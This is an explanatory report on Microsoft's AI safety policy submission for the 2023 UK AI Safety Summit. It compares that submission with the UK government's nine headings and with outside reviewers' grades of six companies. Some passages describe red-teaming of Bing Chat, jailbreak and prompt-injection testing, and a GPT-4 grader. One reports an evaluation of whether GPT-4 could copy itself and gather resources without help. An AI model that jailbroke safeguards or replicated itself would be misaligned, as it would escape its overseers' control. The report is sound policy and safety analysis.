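# Microsoft's AI safety policies for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

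## September and October 2023: what the UK government asked for

In October 2023, Microsoft published *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies: An update prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit*, a 24-page document on how the company tests, secures and monitors its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Microsoft wrote it because the UK government had asked the leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

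The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that meant models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which very few companies could build. Microsoft was an awkward fit for this group because its most capable models came from OpenAI, so much of what it could tell the government about their safety depended on what OpenAI did.

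### The request

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, opened formal talks with other countries and some AI companies on 4 September 2023. Two weeks later, in a written statement to Parliament, the UK government (2023) gave five objectives for the summit. Four were for states or researchers: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, joint safety research, and a showcase of what safe AI could do for the public good. The objective that directly concerned companies was to discuss "appropriate measures that individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". The request for safety policies came under this objective.

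Martyn Landi reported in *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety 'smoke alarm'* that Donelan hoped companies as well as nations would reach some agreement on "responsible capability scaling". She compared it to a smoke alarm. Companies would look for risks and decide beforehand at what level they would respond, and how.

The companies had little time to answer. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October, dates Donelan's request to "last month", meaning September. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers the company had given in a letter of 5 October, so the government had at least one reply three weeks before the public saw it.

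Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published their policies by 27 October. Inflection (2023), a company building a personal AI assistant, published a policy dated 30 October, and the government added it to the list. The UK government's *Policy Updates* page on the summit website linked to each company's answers heading by heading, which made them easy to compare. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body to test new models, on 26 October, and the government expected the institute to continue the discussion of company policies after the summit.

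### The nine areas

The UK government gave every company the same nine headings. The page of company policies that accompanies its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists them with a short explanation of each. Six covered topics on which many of the companies, including Microsoft, had already made promises in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full these eight voluntary promises, known as the White House commitments.

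| Area in the UK request | What it involves | White House commitment on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Deciding in advance which risk levels trigger which safeguards, and when to pause | None |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Measuring what a model can do, and attacking it or provoking it to find out how it causes harm | Internal and external red teaming |
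| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, users and other companies about models, risks and incidents | Information sharing; public reports on capabilities and limitations |
| Security controls, including securing model weights | Protecting systems and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | Safeguards for unreleased weights |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws | Rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws |
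| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks and other signs that AI made or altered something | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying emerging risks and building tools against them | Research on societal risks, including bias and privacy |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Stopping, or at least noticing, harmful use after release | None |
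| Data input controls and audits | Finding and removing training data likely to make a model more dangerous | None |

The six shared areas cover similar subjects but not the same range of models. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, and the White House named GPT-4 among the existing models to be exceeded. The UK definition of frontier AI also includes models that match the best of the day, so the UK's questions covered GPT-4 even though the model-specific White House commitments did not. This changed what Microsoft had to explain, because it had built its most prominent AI product on GPT-4.

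The companies' July commitments covered the other three areas much less. The companies had promised to test for misuse and to share information about attempts to get round safeguards, but they made no separate promise to monitor for misuse once a model was in use. They also did not commit to auditing their training data or to saying under what conditions they would stop.

### Responsible capability scaling

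That last question falls under responsible capability scaling, the heading on which later judgements of the companies mostly turn. The government spelled out what it meant in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a long paper that lists possible practices under each of the nine headings. For capability scaling there are seven:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing it and before deploying it, and keep monitoring afterwards. The assessment would take in unlikely but severe harms. A substantial change, such as giving the model access to plugins, could call for a fresh one.
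2. Set "risk thresholds" in advance, meaning limits on the risk the company will accept. A company might, for instance, aim never to deploy a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Thresholds would include specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.
3. Commit in advance to particular safeguards at each threshold, and take the next step only with those safeguards in place. The company would then assess whatever risk remained, because the safeguards might not be enough. It would inform the government on reaching a threshold, and again before deployment.
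4. Fit the safeguards to the stage of development or release. Internal use is easier to reverse than a public launch, and nobody can recall a model whose weights anyone may download. Small and reversible releases would come first.
5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready. Preparation might include warning customers that they could lose access.
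6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with government authorities and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability, and let outsiders verify that the company does what its policy says. The government's examples include board approval of the policy, named individuals answerable for key decisions, and independent audits.

The second, third and fifth practices make up Donelan's smoke alarm. Suppose a company decides that any model able to give serious help with cyberattacks needs stronger security before even its own staff may use it. The company tests for that ability during training. If the model shows the ability before the security is ready, the company pauses training until the security is in place. This works only if the company has set both the threshold and the response to crossing it.

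The government acknowledged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough for any fixed set of tests to reliably catch every identified risk, and it suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unusual findings from exploratory work. It recommended cautious thresholds, including lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company would act before a model came near the dangerous level.

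The government wrote mainly about risk thresholds, which concern harm, and tied them to the dangerous capabilities a model might show. In its answer, Microsoft wrote about capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a review or a safeguard once reached. The two are closely related, but a company can define a capability threshold without saying how much risk it would accept.

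### The status of the list

None of this was compulsory. The government stated that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that the paper should not be read as policy that companies must enact. It described the list as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and thought those companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. It also accepted that some of the practices might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

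Yet the government also offered the paper as a guide to "what good policy might look like", so it is natural to compare each company's answers with it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because companies were answering under the nine headings by early October at the latest, while the government published the detailed practices only on 27 October, together with the companies' own texts. Some companies may have known about the practices earlier, since the government had worked with companies while drafting the paper. Still, omitting a whole heading is better evidence of a gap in a company's policy than omitting one of the practices under it.

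The government also faced criticism for asking for too little. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), found most of the nine requests reasonable but objected that none called for independent risk assessments. He wanted a panel of actuaries to estimate the danger each company posed, because he thought a company's conduct mattered rather than its written answers. The criticism is a little unfair, since the government's paper does recommend outside evaluators, particularly before deployment, and outside checks on scaling policies. But under those recommendations the company decides whether to let the evaluators in. Soares wanted the overall judgement of risk to be made independently of the company, which the government did not propose in its paper.

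### Microsoft's position in 2023

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a further investment of several billion dollars over several years (Microsoft, 2023). Much of the partnership concerned computing power. OpenAI (2023) said that it trained all its models on supercomputers running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and that Azure would remain its only cloud provider for research and products.

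Microsoft also offered the finished models to the public. It had added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine Bing. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the new Bing had been using GPT-4 for five weeks, so Microsoft's users were trying an early version of the model before OpenAI had announced it. Microsoft also sold businesses and software developers access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service so that they could build their own applications.

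Microsoft ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and the products in which people used them, while OpenAI developed the models. The government's terms did not quite fit this arrangement, because it defined a frontier AI organisation as one that develops frontier AI. Several of the scaling practices make most sense for a developer, who can halt a training run. Others apply just as well to a company that deploys someone else's model, since it can assess a product before launch, hold back a release or cut off access. The government did touch on the division of labour in its practices for model evaluation, where it suggested that developers require the organisations deploying their models to run evaluations suited to the particular use, and give them the information needed to do so.

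Microsoft had made a similar distinction in July, in company commitments that went beyond the White House text. Its model-level promises were more demanding for models it might build than for the OpenAI models it was already selling. Microsoft (2023) promised to refer customers using OpenAI's models on Azure to any red-teaming results OpenAI made available. For highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future", it promised to write a safety plan before training began and to have independent outside experts test the models before release.

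The October document follows the same division. Microsoft asked readers to read its response together with OpenAI's and referred them to OpenAI's Risk-Informed Development Policy for scaling. OpenAI's submission (OpenAI, 2023) was also dated 26 October, but the policy was unfinished. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* could only describe what the policy would contain: evaluations of frontier capabilities, a range of protective actions, and a structure for oversight.

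### The submission and the summary post

Microsoft released two texts for the summit within a day of each other. The longer one, the submission, answers all nine headings and is available as a web page and a PDF. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, dates the submission (Microsoft, 2023) to 26 October, a day before the government announced that the companies' policies had been published. The wording varies slightly between copies. AGORA's plain-text version refers to OpenAI's "Responsible Development Policy", while the PDF uses OpenAI's own name for it, "Risk-Informed Development Policy".

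The shorter text, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments*, is a blog post of 27 October by Natasha Crampton, the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer. It lists five kinds of progress since July, ties each to the White House commitments, and refers readers to the "detailed update" for the rest. Crampton included some news that is not in the submission, such as a contribution to an AI Safety Fund and the red teaming of Bing Image Creator after OpenAI tested its image model DALL-E 3. She wrote nothing about capability scaling. Microsoft's position on thresholds and reviews before release is in the submission.

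## What Microsoft's document said

Two of the submission's 24 pages cover responsible capability scaling. They mostly describe what triggers a safety review before a release, who conducts it, and what Microsoft does between the review and the product's launch. Microsoft wrote much less about training new models and left the details to OpenAI's submission.

### From threshold to release

A frontier model would pass through four steps on its way to the public:

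1. **Threshold.** Microsoft and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a further product or service.
2. **Records.** Teams at the two companies wrote up how they had looked for risks, measured them and reduced them. They included attacks on the model and evaluations by third parties "as appropriate". They worked from OpenAI's experience and from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI systems.
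3. **Joint review.** The records went to the Deployment Safety Board, a body that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. Its review included "model capability discovery", an attempt to find out what the model could do.
4. **Product review.** Microsoft then carried out a second review without OpenAI. It tested the model inside the finished product, where it could add safeguards and check whether they worked.

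Microsoft described all four as existing practice. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment called for them, and had used them on "several frontier models, including GPT-4". In its own submission, OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment". The two statements are compatible if the board reviewed other models after GPT-4, or if Microsoft counted models below the threshold, but neither company named a second model.

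The product review is a sensible addition. A model that is harmless in one product can cause problems in another, for instance one that lets it read live web pages. A company that only deploys a model also still controls the product around it.

The weak point is that Microsoft did not publish its thresholds. Readers could not tell whether they were scores on general tests, amounts of computing power or particular abilities such as writing malicious code, nor could they tell how far GPT-4 exceeded them. Microsoft said a model that reached a threshold would be reviewed, but it tied no safeguards to the thresholds and set no conditions for a pause. The government's practices called for both. Microsoft mentioned policies on "off-limits technology development" but gave no example of what was off limits.

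Microsoft also didn't say who sat on the board, what finding would lead it to refuse a release, or what would happen if the two companies disagreed. Microsoft mentioned only a review, but OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", which implies that the board could also withhold approval from either company. OpenAI also made explicit a limit that Microsoft left implicit, which was that the board dealt with deployment and not with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size. The board therefore could not have provided the pause in development that the government had in mind.

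The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* raised concerns about how little was known of the two companies' arrangements. It was later updated with a note on the board, links to both submissions, and the comment "The details are opaque," which seems fair for 2023. Microsoft later published its own thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has an appendix of them.

Microsoft referred its hardest questions to a Responsible AI Council, chaired by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Below the council, each product group had responsible AI leads who worked with a central Office of Responsible AI. This structure partly provides the named accountability that the government wanted, but Microsoft did not explain whether the council could stop a launch that the joint board had approved, or allow one the board had not approved.

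### What readers found in OpenAI's submission

OpenAI's scaling policy, which the company also called its Preparedness Framework, was unfinished and had no thresholds yet. It was to track four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy.

Unlike Microsoft's submission, OpenAI's contained test results. Before GPT-4's public release, OpenAI had brought in outside experts to look for dangerous abilities. The experts put questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon, but that it made public yet hard-to-find information easier to collect and understand. GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of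 code but was poor at turning them into working cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help.

OpenAI supplied the evidence on GPT-4's weapons knowledge and ability to copy itself, the severe risks that the summit was about. That evidence covered the model itself, but Microsoft's customers used GPT-4 inside Microsoft's products. Microsoft reported no comparable tests for Bing Chat.

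### Bing Chat as the worked example

Microsoft arranged what it did report about Bing Chat under three of the four verbs used throughout its submission: map, measure, manage and govern. The verbs come from the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. Mapping a risk means finding out what harm a system could do, and in what circumstances. Measuring it means finding out how common the harm is and whether safeguards reduce it. Managing it means putting those safeguards in place and continuing to adjust them. Governing covers the rules and responsibilities that ensure the other three are done. In *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint of May 2023, Microsoft had promised to apply the framework to all its AI services, and in July it said it would also confirm this in its contracts with customers.

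The submission summarises the Bing work in about a page and cites a fuller account, Microsoft's white paper *The new Bing* (2023).

Mapping began in late summer 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 with no additional safeguards, trying to make it produce harmful answers. A team from several disciplines then attacked the Bing product itself, in many rounds, before Microsoft opened it to a limited group of users in February 2023. Other testers behaved as ordinary users would, because a chatbot can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it. The red teaming continued after the launch, and Microsoft used the findings to expand its data for improving the system.

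Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur across millions of conversations. To measure frequency, Microsoft developed metrics for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and "ungrounded" answers, which the sources given to the system do not support. A true answer still counts as ungrounded if nobody could verify it from the source text.

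To test Bing for harmful content, Microsoft's specialists wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong. A second chatbot, acting as a user, held those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the results as harmful or not, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those its expert linguists used. Microsoft revised the guidelines until GPT-4's labels agreed well with human ones, and used the labels to calculate how effectively Bing avoided harmful content. It repeated the measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

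Microsoft described this method in enough detail for another company to try something similar. However, GPT-4 was grading a product that ran on GPT-4, so it could miss the same errors the product made, and the comparison with human labels only partly guards against this. Microsoft called the agreement between GPT-4's labels and the human ones "significant" but gave no figure. It also published no failure rates, so outsiders could not judge how safe Bing was at launch or how much it improved afterwards. The closest Microsoft came to reporting a result was saying that ungrounded answers seemed more common for some subjects, including calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices.

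To manage the risks, Microsoft admitted users gradually from a waiting list and required them to sign in. Bing's answers linked to the web pages they drew on. Filters checked what users typed and what the model wrote, and could block an answer or change the subject. A standing set of instructions, the "metaprompt", guided the model's behaviour. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in a single chat.

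Microsoft introduced the cap during the preview, after learning that very long chats could produce answers that were repetitive, unhelpful or not in the intended tone. Months of testing had not prevented the problem. This supports gradual release, since fewer people were exposed to the fault and Microsoft could respond quickly. But the first users were also doing part of the testing, which is tolerable when the fault is an odd tone but much less so when the system helps someone with a weapon.

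Microsoft described the Bing launch without mentioning the Deployment Safety Board, although four pages earlier it had named GPT-4 as a model that the board reviewed. Microsoft did not say when that review took place, what information the board had, or whether the board asked for any of these limits.

### The promise of outside red teaming

By October, Microsoft was "building out external red-teaming capacity" to keep its July promise of outside testing before release for highly capable models that it might train itself. It also named biosecurity and cybersecurity, which the July promise had covered only under the general heading of dangerous capabilities. Both were already in the White House text, which also called for independent experts to take part in testing all major new models within its scope.

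Microsoft did not extend the promise to Bing Chat or any other product built on OpenAI's models. It also did not explain how capable a model would have to be to qualify, how long the experts would have, or what it would do if they found something dangerous. As for publication, the July text offers only summaries for "key stakeholders", in a form that Microsoft considers appropriate.

For its products, Microsoft relied on its own AI Red Team, founded in 2018 and independent of the groups building models and products. The team tested for harmful content, leaks of personal information, and prompt injection, in which text from a user or a third party makes the system do something unintended. It repeated the same attacks because a generative model may respond safely to a prompt once and unsafely the next time. Microsoft was still "implementing processes" to make sure that the team examined every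 generative AI product it classed as high risk, and the submission gives no criteria for that classification.

### Security and flaws

The other headings drew more concrete answers, largely because Microsoft could describe things it already did as a software and cloud company.

Microsoft had a modest role as a model developer, but its security mattered because it also held the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models. OpenAI said it gave these to no one else, so a thief could target either company. In July, Microsoft wrote that model weights "will be" encrypted in storage and in transit where applicable. By October, it described this encryption in the present tense. It also described continuous monitoring for external and internal threats, and time-limited data centre access for staff with an approved reason. It said highly capable models received "more stringent" controls but did not describe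 them. Some reticence is reasonable because a detailed account would help an attacker, but readers cannot judge from the document whether the protection would stop a well-funded state.

Microsoft had a long-standing system for handling flaws discovered by outsiders. A central team received the report, worked with the finder on a repair, and published the details once this was safe for users. In October 2023 Microsoft added a reward programme for AI flaws, which paid up to $15,000 and covered Bing's AI features first. That maximum was close to the $20,000 in OpenAI's programme and far below the $250,000 that Microsoft offered for some of its other software. A dangerous ability in a model is harder to handle than a software bug, because there may be no repair to issue. Microsoft and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had founded in July with Anthropic, Google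 and OpenAI, were still working out a process for telling one another about such abilities.

### Information for users and labels on images

Microsoft's reporting on models followed the same division of labour as its testing. It published "Transparency Notes" for business customers, explaining what a service was for and where it was likely to fail. The note on OpenAI's models started from OpenAI's own documentation. Microsoft also repeated a July promise to publish a yearly report on how it governed AI, but had not yet published the first one.

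Microsoft labelled AI-generated images using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which it had co-founded in 2021. Software that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically sealed record of origin to the image file, so that viewers can check where the image came from. In July, Microsoft expected to finish adding these labels in Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator by the end of 2023. In October, it reported that Bing Image Creator now labelled its images automatically, but did not report the same for Designer. An image can lose its record when someone copies or edits it. Microsoft was exploring "fingerprinting" as a second way to recognise its images, but had not committed to using it.

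### Research, misuse and training data

Microsoft said it had supported 125 new research projects at 75 institutions in 13 countries through a grant programme called Accelerate Foundation Models Research. The call for proposals covered aligning AI with human goals, beneficial uses of AI, and faster discovery in the natural and life sciences, so not all of the projects were research on risk. Microsoft did not say how many projects fell under each subject or how much money was involved.

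Its short answer on misuse describes a working system. The Azure OpenAI Service looked for recurring content or behaviour that suggested a breach of its rules, and Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days for this purpose. Approved customers could have the monitoring switched off if they met certain conditions and confirmed that they would keep to specific uses. The exception has a good privacy reason, but it left some use of the models outside this monitoring, and Microsoft did not say how much. Microsoft had also turned on its content filter by default for Meta's Llama 2 when customers ran it on Microsoft's platform.

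Microsoft's answer on data input controls and audits came closest to missing the government's question, which was about dangerous training data. Microsoft wrote that its product teams may have to assess whether their data is suitable and representative. It then described how it protects customers' data, how websites can signal that they do not want to be scraped, and its offer to pay the legal costs of business customers sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistants. None of this would reveal whether a training set contained, for example, detailed instructions for growing a pathogen. OpenAI was a little more direct, saying that it filtered out some material, including hate speech, adult content and spam, but it did not describe an audit for dangerous knowledge either.

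### Support for licensing

Microsoft ended its answer on capability scaling by asking governments for "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for highly capable frontier models. Under this regime, companies and regulators would exchange information about evaluations and act on it quickly. The submission covers the idea in one paragraph, but Microsoft had developed it at length elsewhere.

In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September, Smith (2023) argued that the risks of frontier models were too important, and their possible scale too uncertain, "to address them through self-regulation alone". He proposed that developers of these models should need a licence. Its conditions might include notifying the regulator before a large training run, assessing the risk of dangerous or breakthrough capabilities, and having internal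 and external experts test the model extensively before release. The data centres that run these models would also need licences, and would have to meet security requirements and know who their customers are. Countries would recognise one another's approvals, much as an aircraft can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

In July, Microsoft had also said that licensing should cover only the small number of very advanced models. It thought the threshold could be based on computing power or capabilities, and that one based on capabilities would probably last better as the technology changed. It left the regulator to set the threshold.

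Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in Smith's licensing proposal, since it could meet the conditions more easily than a small rival. Smith acknowledged that the effect on open-source models needed thought. But the proposal would also have bound Microsoft and its partner, and could have obliged them to warn a regulator of large training runs in advance, which neither company offered to do in its October submission.

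## October 2023: how outside reviewers rated the companies

Within four days of the companies' policies appearing, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had graded them against the government's list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published their "rapid review". It placed Microsoft joint second of six companies, just ahead of OpenAI, whose models Microsoft depended on. The review did not cover Inflection.

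### The Leverhulme review

Fifteen reviewers took part, including researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, specialists in AI regulation, forecasters and people who work on the security of language models. They judged how clearly each company's document matched the 42 practices that the government had described under its nine headings. A practice earned 2 points if the company met it, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The reviewers then converted each company's total into a percentage and a letter grade, from A for 90% or more to F for less than 50%.

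| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | about 69 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | about 62 | C |
| Amazon | 58% | about 49 | E |
| Meta | 48% | about 40 | F |

The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls "excellent" but thought the company could have shown more commitment to protecting model weights, for example through multi-party authorisation, which prevents anyone from accessing the weights without another person's approval. Microsoft lost most of its points on responsible capability scaling because, in their view, it "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy.

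The complaint about weights is fair. Microsoft did not mention a two-person rule, and encryption does little against an employee who already has permission to read the files. The "more stringent" controls that the company didn't describe may have included such a rule, but the reviewers could only rate what Microsoft had written.

The reviewers were arguably too lenient with Microsoft on training data. They criticised Anthropic for treating the government's question about training sets as a question about users' data. Microsoft made the same mistake in much of its answer, but the reviewers didn't mention it in their comments on Microsoft.

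### How much weight the scores can bear

Microsoft and OpenAI are one point apart, which is the difference between rating a single practice "maybe" and rating it "meets". The reviewers' article gives no figure for how often they disagreed, but because the middle category, "maybe", is so loose, a one-point difference is surely too small to be meaningful. It is safer to treat Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as tied.

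The percentages are shares of the possible points, not of the practices met, although the reviewers wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices. A company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would score 50% without clearly meeting any. Microsoft's 63 points could come from 21 practices met and 21 "maybe" met, or from as many as 31 met, one "maybe" met and ten failed. So Microsoft clearly met between half and just under three quarters of the practices.

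A bigger problem is that every practice has equal weight. Preparing to pause a dangerous model is worth two points, and so is doing some safety research, which all six companies did. The reviewers suspected that the government had worded the research practice too broadly. Capability scaling accounts for seven practices, or 14 points, so a company could score zero on scaling, get full marks everywhere else and finish with 83%, ahead of Anthropic. That is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' conclusion that publishing scaling policies was "a particular priority".

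Equal weighting probably helped Microsoft, which has long experience securing software and handling reports of flaws. The reviewers found OpenAI's security slightly weaker than the other companies' but called its safety research "excellent". Giving more weight to research on severe risks, or to tests for dangerous abilities, might well have put OpenAI clearly ahead.

The reviewers described the 42 items as policies that companies "should be following", although the government had not prescribed any of them. A company could in principle leave one out for a good reason and still lose two points. The government had encouraged this reading, though. In its press release, it said the processes offered "inspiration and best practices", and in a written answer published by the UK Parliament after the summit, it said it had issued the list "to share best practice". It added that it was pleased to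 see the companies' policies published, because this allowed public scrutiny, but it did not grade them.

The reviewers made few claims for their method. They invited criticism and more detailed analyses, and put their scoring spreadsheet online so that readers could change the marks and see how the totals changed. Their work is most useful for finding gaps common to the whole industry. For instance, no company met the practice of preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, including by rapidly withdrawing a model. Microsoft could have addressed this gap without OpenAI's help, since it controlled access to the models on Azure. It wrote that it regularly tested its incident response plans, but did not say whether they included taking a model offline.

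### Did Microsoft simply point to OpenAI?

The complaint about capability scaling can be checked against the submission, practice by practice.

| Practice in the government's list | What Microsoft offered | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before development and deployment | Joint and product reviews before release, with red teaming afterwards; no assessment before training | Partly met |
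| Set risk thresholds | Unpublished capability thresholds that trigger a review; no stated limit on acceptable risk | Partly met at best |
| Commit to safeguards at each threshold | No safeguard tied to a threshold | Not met |
| Fit safeguards to the stage of release | Separate checks on model and product; gradual release of Bing Chat | Mostly met |
| Prepare to pause | No condition for a pause and no plan for one | Not met |
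| Share risk assessments with governments and companies | Work on a disclosure process between companies; support for licensing; no promise to send assessments to a government | Partly met at best |
| Accountability and outside verification | A council with named chairs; no outside check on the review process | Partly met |

On the reviewers' scale this comes to somewhere between three and six points out of 14, depending on how generous the marker is.

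The phrase "simply refers" is inaccurate, since Microsoft also described the joint board and its own product review. OpenAI thought the board had some of the features people associate with responsible scaling policies, including a focus on the most capable systems and a strong emphasis on adversarial testing. The companies had already used the joint board's procedure on GPT-4, so it was more than a promise to write a policy.

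But the missing items are the ones that make a scaling policy binding. If no safeguard is attached to a threshold, people at the company decide what to do after the threshold is crossed. Microsoft relied on OpenAI for these items, but OpenAI had not finished any of them, so reading the two submissions together, as Microsoft asked, does not fill the gap.

The thresholds are harder to judge. The UK government wrote that companies' thresholds "may be made public" for outside scrutiny, so publication was optional and Microsoft could have met much of this practice without publishing anything.

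As a deployer, Microsoft could reasonably leave OpenAI to explain when OpenAI would stop a training run, but Microsoft was responsible for warning the businesses that bought GPT-4 through Azure that they might lose access.

Anthropic, the best-scoring company, was the only one with a published scaling policy. Under that policy, it would stop training more capable models if tests showed that a model had reached the next level of danger before the required protections were ready. Microsoft had published no such conditions. Commenters on *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a forum post, disagreed about how demanding Anthropic's policy was. One argued that the condition might never hold Anthropic back, because it could always complete its own list of security measures and continue. Another replied that the policy was meant to work that way, because a company that can avoid a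 pause by being ready has a reason to get ready early. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later compared Anthropic's policy with the same UK guidance, and its main recommendations included defining risk thresholds that others could verify.

### Soares and Gray: were the policies any good?

The forum post was a copy of a 31 October article by Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, with contributions from Matthew Gray. They knew the results of the Leverhulme review, which had checked whether the companies' documents matched the government's list, but they asked whether the policies were good.

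Soares would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He believed that any technical work bringing smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk, and he wanted an indefinite halt. A company that planned to keep building more capable models could hardly have passed, however good its thresholds, so the F is very weak evidence about Microsoft in particular. His ranking is more informative, although he based it on what he called a skim.

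He ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind. Google DeepMind was third, after a large gap, and Microsoft was just below it. Amazon was far below Microsoft, and Meta was lower still. Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal, DeepMind far above Microsoft, and Amazon only modestly below Microsoft.

All three rankings put Amazon fifth and Meta last. They differ mainly on OpenAI, which the Leverhulme reviewers placed level with Microsoft. Soares and Gray both placed it well above Microsoft, for reasons that had little to do with the number of practices covered. Gray praised OpenAI for admitting that existing methods of controlling AI would fail on systems much smarter than people, and for setting itself a four-year deadline to solve the problem, though he thought the deadline wildly unrealistic. Microsoft made no comparable statement. Gray described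 Microsoft as an experienced technology company "along for the ride with OpenAI", concerned mainly with short-term security and more interested in running the data centre for frontier models than in bringing about an explosion in machine intelligence.

This description is harsh but fits the submission fairly well. Microsoft wrote most confidently about what any large cloud company has to do. The submission has very little for readers worried about weapons or loss of control, though those who want to know whether customers' data is safe will rate it highly.

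Soares originally ranked Microsoft above DeepMind. In an earlier draft he wrote that DeepMind seemed to be steering the discussion towards short-term problems of bias, and that Microsoft was "throwing up less smoke and mirrors". Gray persuaded him to swap them. The published article still shows traces of the first version. In it, Soares says that Microsoft comes close to giving lip service to the right priorities, or narrowly does so, while DeepMind does not. This is odd, given that he ranks DeepMind higher, and suggests that he did not hold his view of the two companies firmly.

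### Biological risk

Gray argued for the swap partly because he thought DeepMind's answers were as good as or better than Microsoft's under all nine headings. His most striking evidence was that Microsoft "never once brings up biorisks, catastrophes, nuclear risks, etc." DeepMind had mentioned bias, but in the same sentence it gave the example of an AI system helping a user assemble a bioweapon, so it evidently had catastrophic risks in mind.

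The surviving text of Microsoft's submission does not match this on biological risk. Microsoft says in the passage on outside red teaming that the tests will cover dangerous capabilities, "including related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". The AGORA copy has the same sentence.

Neither copy is certain to match the text Gray read. AGORA collected its text in October 2024, and the surviving PDF is a later copy. The two also use different names for OpenAI's policy, so someone changed at least one phrase. Microsoft may have added the reference to biosecurity after Gray read the document. Coverage from the time does not settle the matter. Microsoft's covering post of 27 October does not mention biology. An early article by the Futurum Group, an advisory firm, reports the plan for outside red teams, which comes immediately before the biosecurity sentence, but leaves out the subjects they would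 test.

Gray more likely missed the word, which appears once in 24 pages, in the middle of a paragraph about internal procedures. The White House commitments had already named biological risks, so Microsoft had no obvious reason to leave the subject out in October and add it quietly later.

Correcting the error weakens Gray's contrast between Microsoft and DeepMind but doesn't remove it. DeepMind's mention of a bioweapon was also a single example in a list, so on this evidence the two companies are closer than he thought. However, Microsoft was describing future tests of models it might one day train, and the surviving text doesn't mention nuclear weapons or catastrophes. Gray also gave Microsoft no credit for directing readers to OpenAI's submission, which contained actual test results on biological and nuclear weapons. Withholding credit is defensible if the aim is to judge what Microsoft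 itself was thinking about, but less so if it is to judge how well anyone had checked the models in Microsoft's products.

### Other readings

*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, objected to the Leverhulme method of marking one answer at a time. Mowshowitz thought this was the wrong way to judge a policy and that it underrated OpenAI, which in his view clearly had the second-best set of policies. Otherwise he found the order about right. He described Amazon and Microsoft as saying "that's not my department". This is fair to Microsoft on training but not on release, where the company claimed responsibility and described a procedure. His agreement with Soares is some support for ranking OpenAI higher, but it may not be independent, since he mentions a source who put OpenAI on a par with Anthropic, as Gray had done.

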